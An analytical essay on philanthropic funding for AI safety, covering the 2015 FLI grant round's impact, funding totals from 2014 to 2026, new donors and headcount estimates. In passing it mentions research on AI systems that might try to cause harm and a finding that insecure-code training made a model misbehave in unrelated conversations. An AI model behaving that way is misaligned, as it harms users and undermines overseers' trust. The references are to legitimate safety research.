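In its 2015 write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that the round would have funded the extra proposals without its help. Musk was the only other donor and seemed unlikely to raise the cap. The staff later became less sure. *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, but that FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants.

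If FLI would have found room for four of the eight projects anyway, Open Philanthropy's money paid for the other four and for larger budgets for everyone else. That money wouldn't have been wasted, especially when the budgets were so small, but its effect would differ from the one the staff claimed in 2015. Judging by first-year reports, six of the eight projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

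Even the 2015 claim concerned only this round. In the same write-up, the staff thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere. They did not see this as a major problem, because they also wanted the field's first formal grant competition to go well and did not want to discourage talented applicants. A project that FLI turned down could still have gone ahead with another funder, so the number of extra projects in the round is an upper limit on the amount of extra research.

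Open Philanthropy may have changed the results almost as much through Amodei, who sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants. The staff believed those four would probably not have advanced without him.

### What the 2017 evaluation found

The evaluators began with FLI's own count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops in about a year and a half. These numbers are weak evidence of the money's effect, because established academics publish papers whoever funds them, and FLI counted workshops that grantees had merely "participated in". The evaluators' sorting of the projects is more useful.

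| Projects | Number | Would they have happened without the round? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | no judgement |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations within effective altruism | 8 | somewhat likely, in similar form |
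| CFAR and its summer programme, SPARC | 2 | no judgement |

These groups include at most 29 projects, so at least eight of the 37 received no description. The evaluators judged only nine, about a quarter, unlikely to have happened without the round. Adding the four best for field growth makes 13, or just over a third, which is probably the most generous reading the evaluation supports.

The judgements are also rough. Daniel Dewey, who made most of them, had low confidence in them because nobody had studied the projects in depth. He was also partly evaluating his own work, since he had helped FLI run the round before Open Philanthropy hired him. FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. The evaluators avoided naming most projects in case they damaged someone's reputation unfairly, so outsiders can't check whether the nine were the right ones.

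Dewey and Lempel hoped that the round had done more good indirectly, by prompting AI researchers in neighbouring fields to think about safety and by making the subject look more legitimate. The round also helped fund a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student, ran at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016, and the evaluators thought it had helped the field. They couldn't say how large these benefits were, and they credited little of them to Open Philanthropy's own grant because the round would have gone ahead anyway. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less confident that they were worth the time he had spent.

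The evaluators were surprised by how cheap many projects were. A typical three-year project received around $60,000 a year, less than they expected a single graduate student to cost. A professor can't reorganise a laboratory around that amount. It may cover part of a student's costs or some summer salary, alongside larger grants for other subjects. FLI had chosen to make smaller grants so that it could support more people, which probably introduced more researchers to the subject but made any of them less likely to change direction.

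### Relabelling

By 2017 the evaluators had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that only nominally addressed AI safety. They feared that some researchers would use the money to continue work they would have done anyway, instead of trying to solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. They gave no examples and did not estimate how common this was.

Researchers could have relabelled existing work as AI safety to win a grant, because FLI invited proposals on computer security and formal methods, both decades-old fields. It took the sensible precaution of asking finalists to explain how their proposal fitted into their current research and to list all their other funding.

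Even with this information, it can be hard to tell whether a grant added safety research. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to extend KeYmaera, his tool for proving the safety of machines such as cars and aircraft, to machines that rely on AI. The project openly continued his earlier work. How much the grant added depends on whether he would have done the AI part anyway, which neither his proposal nor a count of his papers can show.

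A comparison with the losing finalists would help much more. Roughly half of the groups that FLI invited to the second stage won grants, so the winners and losers near the cutoff were probably similar. If both later published about the same amount on AI safety, the grants changed little. But Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals, so outsiders don't know whom to compare.

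### The National Science Foundation and DARPA

Government agencies have far more money for AI research than FLI did, so even a slight influence on them could matter more than the grants. The 2017 evaluators suggested two possible cases of such influence, but there is specific evidence of a link for only one.

The NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* of 28 August 2015 invited proposals on AI systems that monitor themselves, recognise their own limits and "behave as intended". According to Open Philanthropy, NSF programme director Hector Munoz-Avila had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell had argued for wording similar to FLI's call for proposals. Munoz-Avila is one of the two contacts on the NSF's letter, which fits this account, but the account is second-hand and connects the NSF with the open letter rather than with Musk's money. The evaluators did not know whether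 the grant round had played any part.

However, the NSF offered no new money. It described the invitation as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and applicants had to compete with everyone else for the same core budget. At most, Russell made proposals on these topics somewhat more welcome, which is a real but probably small effect of a warning on a government agency.

DARPA's programme on "explainable" AI was much larger, but the case for a link is much weaker. The evaluators said it "may be related" to the interest and press coverage around the round, though they had no specific information about a causal connection. The timing fits, since DARPA began planning the programme in 2015, when newspapers were writing a lot about superintelligence. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA's call for proposals, gives a reason that didn't depend on warnings from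 Musk or Hawking. The most effective new AI systems were also the hardest to understand, and soldiers and intelligence analysts would need to know when to trust them.

A clearer link came eight years later, in 2023, when the NSF launched a programme on the safety of machine-learning systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* describes research on making systems withstand extreme events and on monitoring them for unsafe behaviour. Here a philanthropic funder of AI safety clearly helped to shape a government programme, but as a partner and long after the first wave.

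### What the grantees did next

Most of the grantees who already worked on AI safety stayed in the field. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 and made the control of advanced AI his main subject. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study machines that act as a human operator would have chosen. He later led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop a way to train AI models from human feedback. He founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

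Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to work out how a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, even though people procrastinate and make mistakes. He later founded Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. In 2025 he and his colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

These are impressive careers, but the round deserves little credit for them. Russell had co-written the May 2014 article with Hawking, Christiano had been writing about the control of AI for years, and Evans worked at Bostrom's institute. They probably would have continued with other money, especially after Open Philanthropy began giving on a larger scale in 2016.

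The money may have mattered more to AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. The project was so small that a year's part-time salary could easily have determined whether it continued. Its founder, Katja Grace, received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) wrote that this grant and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute were enough to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016. She said the project was "no longer in urgent need of support", which suggests that it had been. AI Impacts survived and later ran some of the largest surveys of AI researchers' opinions.

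The University of Oxford expected the $1.5 million grant for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre to make its Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI, but the university closed the institute in April 2024. Some of the work continued at CSER in Cambridge and in the institute's former AI governance programme, which had become an independent organisation under Allan Dafoe in 2021. The grant helped to train people and start a line of research, but did not secure them a permanent place at Oxford.

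The academics from outside the existing network are a better test, because the warnings were supposed to bring such people in. The most convincing example is Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, who received $200,000 for work on building moral judgement into AI. He later set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon to study how advanced AI agents could cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gave it $500,000 and the Center on Emerging Risk Research promised another $3 million, according to CAIF's *Announcements*. One of his doctoral students, Caspar Oesterheld, then won an AI safety fellowship from FLI. An outsider who attracts new funders and trains students in the subject adds the kind of research capacity that grant programmes are meant to create, though the FLI grant may have been only one of several reasons he changed direction.

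Long Ouyang received $99,750 for a project on computer programs that do what a user means rather than what the user literally asked for. He later joined OpenAI and was the first author of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, a method that OpenAI soon used for ChatGPT. The paper's aim was similar to that of the funded project, but the method also made language models much more useful as products, so people disagree about whether to call such work safety.

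Others moved away or continued as before. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who had a grant to make AI systems explain themselves, left in 2018 to run AI research at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Stefano Ermon of Stanford received FLI grants in 2015 and 2018, but he became best known for diffusion models, which generate images and other data. He also co-founded a company to build diffusion-based language models. Platzer, now in Germany, continued to develop methods for proving that machines are safe.

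This sample leans towards well-known people, and a grantee who quietly dropped the subject would be harder to notice. Even so, it is clear enough that insiders generally stayed, and probably would have without the grants, while established professors rarely moved their main research to AI safety for a few years of modest funding. Conitzer is the exception among those described here, and one or two more like him could have justified much of the cost.

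### FLI's later rounds

In July 2018 FLI gave about $2 million from Musk's original $10 million pledge to ten more projects. The two rounds together used at most $8 million of the pledge. FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna said this round focused more narrowly on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). Of the lead researchers funded in 2015, only Evans and Ermon won again. The other eight recipients included Dafoe, who received $276,000 for his governance programme, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI at the Australian National University.

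FLI changed its approach in 2021, when it launched doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin (*Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships*, 2021). They were part of a $25 million grants programme, described on FLI's podcast, on the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. A doctoral fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. A student can specialise in AI safety on this funding, which was often not possible on a share of a professor's $60,000 grant.

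The fellowships also make it harder to relabel other research as safety work. Research on preventing collisions between self-driving cars, for example, qualifies only if it is part of a plan to reduce existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 doctoral fellows, eight of whom started in 2022 and only two in 2025. One fellow, Zhijing Jin, is already an assistant professor at Toronto, where her group publishes on AI safety.

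FLI has since become wary of where its fellows might work afterwards. Fellows must promise to give away half of their gross pay if they join a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind within two years of finishing. FLI considers such a move harmful even if the person joins a safety team, so it would no longer count Christiano's move to OpenAI after his FLI grant as a success. It accepted no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and gave no date for reopening them.

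FLI's other grants have also funded work well beyond AI safety. In July 2024 it announced 16 grants for what it called problem-solving AI, including one for a researcher in Kenya studying AI's role in reducing maternal deaths (Future of Life Institute, *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI*, 2024). Measuring FLI's spending on AI safety therefore requires checking the grant titles before adding up the amounts.

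## Grant records from 2014 to 2026

Adding up grants is even harder for the whole field, and nobody has published one consistent series for the whole period. The best figures for 2014 to 2016 count money when organisations spent it. Most later figures count it when a funder awards it, and many cover only one funder. The broad picture is still clear enough. Philanthropic money for AI safety grew from under $2 million in 2014 to more than $1 billion in expected grants for 2026, with the steepest rise after 2024. A handful of donors gave most of it, and the largest had started giving years before the 2023 letters.

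### What organisations spent, 2014 to 2017

Sebastian Farquhar, in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), counted only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. By this definition, the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work in 2014. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of programme.

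Spending nearly doubled in 2015, but the figure for that year includes none of Musk's gift. University money usually takes months to get through the administration, so Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent none of their grants in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. He attributed most of the 2015 growth to MIRI and the first company researchers to work on the subject.

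Musk's gift could reasonably be recorded as any of four amounts for 2015. He pledged $10 million in January, FLI awarded about $7 million in July (including some of Open Philanthropy's money), and it had paid out about $2.6 million by December, none of which the grantees had yet spent, on Farquhar's assumption. The field's spending doubled in 2016, but counting the whole pledge in 2015 would make it appear to peak at $13 million that year and then collapse.

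The grant round does show up in the 2016 total. If all 37 grants fit Farquhar's definition, 37 per cent of their value is about $2.5 million, roughly three quarters of that year's increase. That is the most the round could have added, since some of the projects would have gone ahead anyway. Even so, no other change in the early totals is so directly connected to the first wave.

The company figures are much rougher because Farquhar assumed that each researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. A researcher who left a poorly paid non-profit job for OpenAI could therefore add about ten times as much to the total without doing any more work. Several important researchers made such moves in 2016, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of research.

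Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which he called a very loose guess. He also worried about a "funding cliff" in 2018, when FLI's grants and several others would run out together.

### One funder's large grants

Open Philanthropy was by then becoming the main funder, and its grants were much larger than FLI's. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field compiled from public records, Open Philanthropy gave $1.19 million to technical AI safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. The 2016 amount happens to match Farquhar's total for the whole field, but the two figures measure different things. A single $30 million general support grant to OpenAI made up most of the 2017 total.

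Open Philanthropy's public grants database then records about $4.3 million for 2018, $63.8 million for 2019 and $19.6 million for 2020. Interest in AI safety did not rise and fall that sharply. The 2019 figure includes all $55 million of a grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that was meant to last five years. If that grant is spread evenly over the five years, the total rises by about half between 2019 and 2020, from roughly $20 million to $31 million, instead of falling by about 70 per cent. Comparing single years in this database with the dates of open letters therefore mostly means comparing the letters with the timing of a few large grants.

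The totals also depend on how the compiler counts. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy's individual grants add up to $177 million, but its annual totals add up to about $305 million. The dataset has only $1.04 million for interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, although Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for it in a single 2023 grant. The dataset is useful for finding large grants and their dates, but its totals for particular research topics are unreliable.

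### The cryptocurrency years

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety from 2015 to 2024, by the larger of the two counts above. The gift would be far larger than anything else in a chart of the field's funding, but including it would be misleading because FLI has not given most of it out as grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* includes only $39 million in individual grants from FLI.

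FLI listed eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a non-profit funding platform. One was $1 million for HITRECORD, a media company. The list leaves out what FLI spends on its own campaigns and policy work.

In the same year, MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and a smaller gift from Buterin. High cryptocurrency prices explain the timing of these gifts, and of Tallinn's larger grants that year, better than any warning does.

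The FTX Future Fund also depended on cryptocurrency wealth. It opened in February 2022 and within about six months had paid $18.7 million to named AI safety projects. Including estimates for its other AI safety spending, the total was perhaps $32 million. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, received $6.6 million in a single grant. After FTX went bankrupt that November, some recipients had to return grant money.

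*A Genealogy of AI Safety* compares the $18.7 million with a pledge of about $160 million. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the fund also supported biosecurity and other causes. But the bankruptcy removed a large new funder only months before the 2023 letters, so total giving could easily have fallen that year even if the letters had persuaded many people.

### What happened after the 2023 letters

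Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell in late 2023 and 2024, when grants should have risen if the pause letter and the extinction statement had quickly persuaded large donors to give more.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted in October 2024, is based on a few hours of sorting these grants, mostly by title. Open Philanthropy had awarded $28 million so far that year, 68 per cent of it for evaluations and benchmarking, or building tests of what AI models can do. Excluding evaluations and benchmarking, funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 per cent in two years. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction during the same period.

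The real fall was probably smaller. The 2024 figure was a projection from an incomplete year, and Open Philanthropy often adds grants to its database late. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), gave a higher full-year figure of roughly $50 million for technical research grants, including about $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents. The remaining $25 million or so was about 60 per cent below 2022. This comparison is rough, because Berger may have defined technical research differently from the analyst.

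Multi-year grants make the 2022 peak look higher too. Redwood, for example, received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $5.3 million the next, but the drop doesn't show that it halved its research. The peak year also varies between counts. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts the peak of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2021, at $81.7 million.

The analyst left out evaluations because a test can reveal that a system is dangerous without making it safer. That's a fair reason if the aim is to measure research on controlling AI. But most people in the field count evaluations as safety work, and a funder who moves money into them hasn't stopped funding safety.

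Still, even a fall of half would be surprising after such prominent warnings. Berger wrote that spending had been "too slow" and that his organisation was now trying to catch up. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointing results from earlier technical grants, and admitted that his team had been slow to see how progress in AI was making technical research more useful.

Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, also thought a shortage of grantmakers had limited them. But he added that when his colleagues looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

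Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants shrank while its total giving grew. It recommended about $400 million in grants to all causes in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022, and expected to pass $700 million in 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023), even though a fall in the stock market had made it scale back its plans. So a warning can convince a foundation that a problem is urgent and still have no effect on its grants for a year or two, because it has nobody to read the applications.

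Other records for the same period show funding rising. Jaan Tallinn's main grant programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), grew from about $18 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024. Most of this money goes to AI safety. The timing is consistent with the letters having had an effect, but Tallinn had already been funding the field for more than a decade and had helped to found the institute that published the first letter.

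Money for AI governance also rose. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, it rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million the next year and $18.4 million the year after. After nearly tripling in 2022, it grew more slowly in percentage terms in 2023, the year of the letters. That makes the 2023 increase harder to credit to the pause letter, even though the letter was mostly about regulation.

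In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy (2024) reported that it had decided to expand its work on global catastrophic risks, including AI, and connected this decision with a chaotic couple of years in the world around it. The decision may well have contributed to later growth, but it took time to lead to grants.

Broader totals for these two years are inconclusive. The figures behind *Historical EA funding data*, a post about funders connected with effective altruism, show that longtermist grants fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024. These grants are meant to protect humanity's long-term future, and AI is a major part of them. The post originally described a general decline in giving, but its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for more funders and for grants missing from the public databases. The records don't show a surge of money after the letters, but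 they are too incomplete to establish that giving fell across the whole field.

### The rise in 2025 and 2026

The largest increases came after 2024. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing more people and organisations into the subject). It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

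The head of this work gave two reasons for the increase. She expected transformative AI sooner than before, because of faster progress, AI agents that write code, the leading companies' revenue growth and her own daily use of AI. She also expected many new donors to arrive and wanted organisations to be ready to use the donations well. She did not mention any open letter, though one could have had an indirect influence.

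Much of the money will last several years. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Kairos, which helps students and others enter the field, has $50 million for two years.

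The grants to Redwood, Epoch and Kairos total about $188 million if counted when awarded, but about $83 million a year if spread over the period in which they are spent. If Coefficient makes fewer such grants in 2027, the total it awards could fall sharply while all these organisations are still growing.

Coefficient's public database is a poor guide to the current year. On 1 November 2026, Manifund found that it listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that cover most of Coefficient's AI work, compared with $409 million for 2025. Anyone relying on the database would think that giving was falling, but it was missing the grants to Resolution and Redwood.

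Manifund also estimates what the other funders give. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million from eight funders, and its expected figures for 2026 to about $1.85 billion from 13. The second total is much less certain than the first, and for several funders it mixes targets with grants:

- **Longview Philanthropy**, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Manifund expects $200 million in 2026, based on a target in hiring material that Longview has since removed. In July, an earlier version, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), had $350 million, a guess made by doubling the growth over half a year in a total on Longview's website.
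- **Macroscopic**, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give "up to" $100 million in 2026. It also funds animal welfare and work on democracy.
- **The OpenAI Foundation**, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. The estimate for 2026 is $250 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that includes defence against biological and computer attacks and AI's effects on young people. It still had not published a list of recipients by 1 November.

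These totals count some money twice because funders give to each other. Manifund thinks this makes little difference overall, which is probably true as long as Coefficient is so much larger than the other funders. Even without the less certain estimates, Coefficient and SFF alone total more than $1 billion for 2026.

By August 2026, Manifund's grant database, described in *Announcing Trace*, listed $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003. The giving expected for this one year equals about two thirds of that total. The database has its own weaknesses, since Manifund used AI to label most of the grants by cause and filled gaps with its best guesses.

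The table lists the main figures in order. Figures from before and after a change of definition aren't comparable, so growth rates calculated across the change are unreliable.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the whole field, existential risk only (AI Impacts) |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Same, but a forecast |
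| 2017 | $43.2 million | New definition: Open Philanthropy's awards only, including $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2018 | $4.3 million | Same funder, from its database |
| 2019 | $63.8 million | Same, including $55 million for one policy institute over five years |
| 2020 | $19.6 million | Same |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | New definition: Open Philanthropy's technical awards (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) |
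| 2022 | $62.1 million | New definition: technical awards without evaluations (*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*) |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | Same |
| 2024 | $168 million | New definition: technical work, security and field-building (Coefficient Giving) |
| 2025 | $351 million | Same |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Same, expected for the full year |
| 2025 | $566 million | New definition: eight funders, with some double counting (Manifund) |
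| 2026 | $1.85 billion | 13 funders, expected, with some double counting |

The choice of definition matters most around 2024. Open Philanthropy's giving that year was $10.8 million in the projection without evaluations, about $50 million for all technical research, or $168 million for technical work plus security and field-building. Compared with the $43.4 million for 2023, giving would appear to have fallen by about three-quarters using the lowest figure, or nearly quadrupled using the highest.

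### How few donors there are

Coefficient accounts for about 72 per cent of Manifund's 2025 total and about 54 per cent of the total expected for 2026. Most of its money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though their share has fallen. Other donors supplied about 15 per cent of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. That is about a fifth of the more than $1 billion that Berger (2026) reported for all causes in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Neither gave a separate figure for AI.

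Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through other funders. SFF's annual total rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026 because Moskovitz joined the main 2026 round and provided $29 million of it. Tallinn, another large donor, provided $34 million, so his giving through SFF stayed roughly level. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86 per cent of the money in the 2025 round, or about $29 million, went to AI.

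Tallinn and Moskovitz are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform where independent evaluators advise several donors at once. It expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give around $5 million.

Recipients can seem to have more independent funders than they do. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its main supporters. The Center was built with money from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called.

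Because AI safety funding is so concentrated, a dip in the annual totals could mean only that one foundation was struggling to hire, whereas a dip across hundreds of independent donors might mean a wider loss of interest. A warning could also have a large effect on funding by persuading one couple, and almost none by persuading a thousand ordinary donors.

### Have the warnings brought in new donors?

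The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* argued that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders had long been in the field. Money from new donors is a useful test of whether the public warnings had an effect, since donors who were already committed didn't need to hear them.

The claim was clearly right about 2025. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and SFF, all founded before 2020, gave about 94 per cent of Manifund's total for that year. Longview is a partial exception because it directs other people's money, and some of its clients may be new. It more than doubled its AI safety giving in 2025 but doesn't publish a client list.

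Several newer funders have since grown quickly. The best counterexample is probably the Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a Swedish sister foundation. It pools money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries" and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months and expected to raise around $100 million in 2026. Since most donors are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many are new to AI safety.

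Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, set up a foundation for technological risks with his sister Lisa in 2023. In September 2026 he committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, also started a fund in 2023. His AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised more than $30 million from several donors and made over 150 grants. Neither the foundation nor the fund existed before the second wave of warnings, but 2023 was also the first full year of ChatGPT, which may also have prompted the giving.

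Manifund expects these three together to give about $150 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of its projected total. Including the OpenAI Foundation raises new funders' share to about 22 per cent, but that foundation is hard to call a convert because its wealth comes from OpenAI and its giving follows from how the company was restructured.

Established foundations have mostly given small amounts to AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists two grants, totaling $450,000, for international meetings of scientists on AI risk. The Packard and McGovern foundations also backed the AI Safety Fund, along with Tallinn, four AI companies and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The fund began in late 2023 with just over $10 million (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund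 Grantees*). It now appears to be winding down. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million of its own to AI safety in 2025.

Foundations have committed much more money to AI in a broader sense. In October 2025, ten of them launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme (Klein, 2026, *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research*). Its subjects include democracy, education, work and culture, so most of the money would fall outside all the definitions in the table. AI's prominence seems to have led these foundations to fund work on AI, but not mainly on the danger that the 2023 signatories described.

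New donors may also fail to give what they promise. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

The largest group of possible new donors works at the AI companies. A Coefficient recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicted in April 2026 that billions would soon arrive, partly from company employees. The platform's founders tested it with a $1 million round, which attracted 581 applications and funded 33 projects.

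*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 model of future giving, bases its main result on just two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. From about $311 billion in gross assets, it forecasts $6.84 billion a year for AI safety in a strict sense, more than three times the total Manifund expects in 2026. The large increase in available money would start in 2028. Most of the wealth is still in shares that its owners can't easily sell, and the forecast depends heavily on share prices and on how much the owners decide to give to AI safety rather than to other causes.

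Even if the money arrives, much of it will come from people who had cared about AI risk for years and who made their money building AI. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, was discussing AI risk with Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011 and advising Open Philanthropy on grants in 2015.

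## New organisations, headcounts and how long they lasted

Grants add research capacity only if they pay for people who stay in the field. The best-known count of people working on AI safety is Stephen McAleese's. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) he put the total at about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

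By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold. McAleese also changed what he counted, so the growth can't simply be credited to ChatGPT or the second wave of warnings, though both came within those years.

### What the headcounts include

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to find organisations. He then checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and made what he called "an intuitive guess" at how many staff it had.

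In 2022 he meant to count only work on existential risk from advanced AI. Several readers still thought his non-technical figures were too high, and one suggested about 55 people instead of about 100. In response, he cut some estimates, reducing the one for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge to four people. In 2025 he counted 25 people at the same centre, although one of its own researchers thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. He also added 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator that did not exist in 2022. Non-technical work clearly grew, but probably by much less than fivefold on a constant definition.

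The technical count is more likely to be too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs, compared with the 10 McAleese counted, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

Companies and universities are hard to count because so many people there work on safety part of the time. McAleese included only company teams that work on it full-time, so his total excludes an engineer who spends one day a week on safety. It also excludes a professor who studies the reliability of language models without calling it AI safety. Replying to a 2024 forum question about an older estimate of 400 people, he wrote that he suspected academic numbers had grown faster than the new organisations he was tracking. By contrast, Olson (2026),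 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The figures for earlier years are much less reliable. McAleese's 2025 model gives every organisation its present staff for every year since it opened. The model therefore shows 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began, and about 50 people in the whole technical field in 2015. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His curve can't show whether people arrived after the first wave, because it depends on founding dates and today's staff.

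Other estimates suggest that public warnings mostly didn't draw researchers into AI safety, at least not quickly. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 100 researchers worked on technical AI safety, up from about 30 in 2017. Vox estimated about 50 for 2020. If there were already nearly 30 people in 2015, the field barely grew in the two years after Musk's gift. However, such a count would miss most of the professors who received FLI grants, because they spent only a small part of their time on the funded project.

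*A Genealogy of AI Safety* has the nearest thing to a count for 2026, a map of about 115 organisations. McAleese's two lists also have about 115 entries, but this doesn't mean the field stopped growing, because the map includes funders, while McAleese lists a few organisations twice, once for technical work and once for policy.

### When the organisations began

Founding dates are better evidence than the reconstructed headcounts. Counting the entries in McAleese's lists by year gives the following:

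| Year founded | Technical | Policy, governance and advocacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2015 | 5 | 6 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 |

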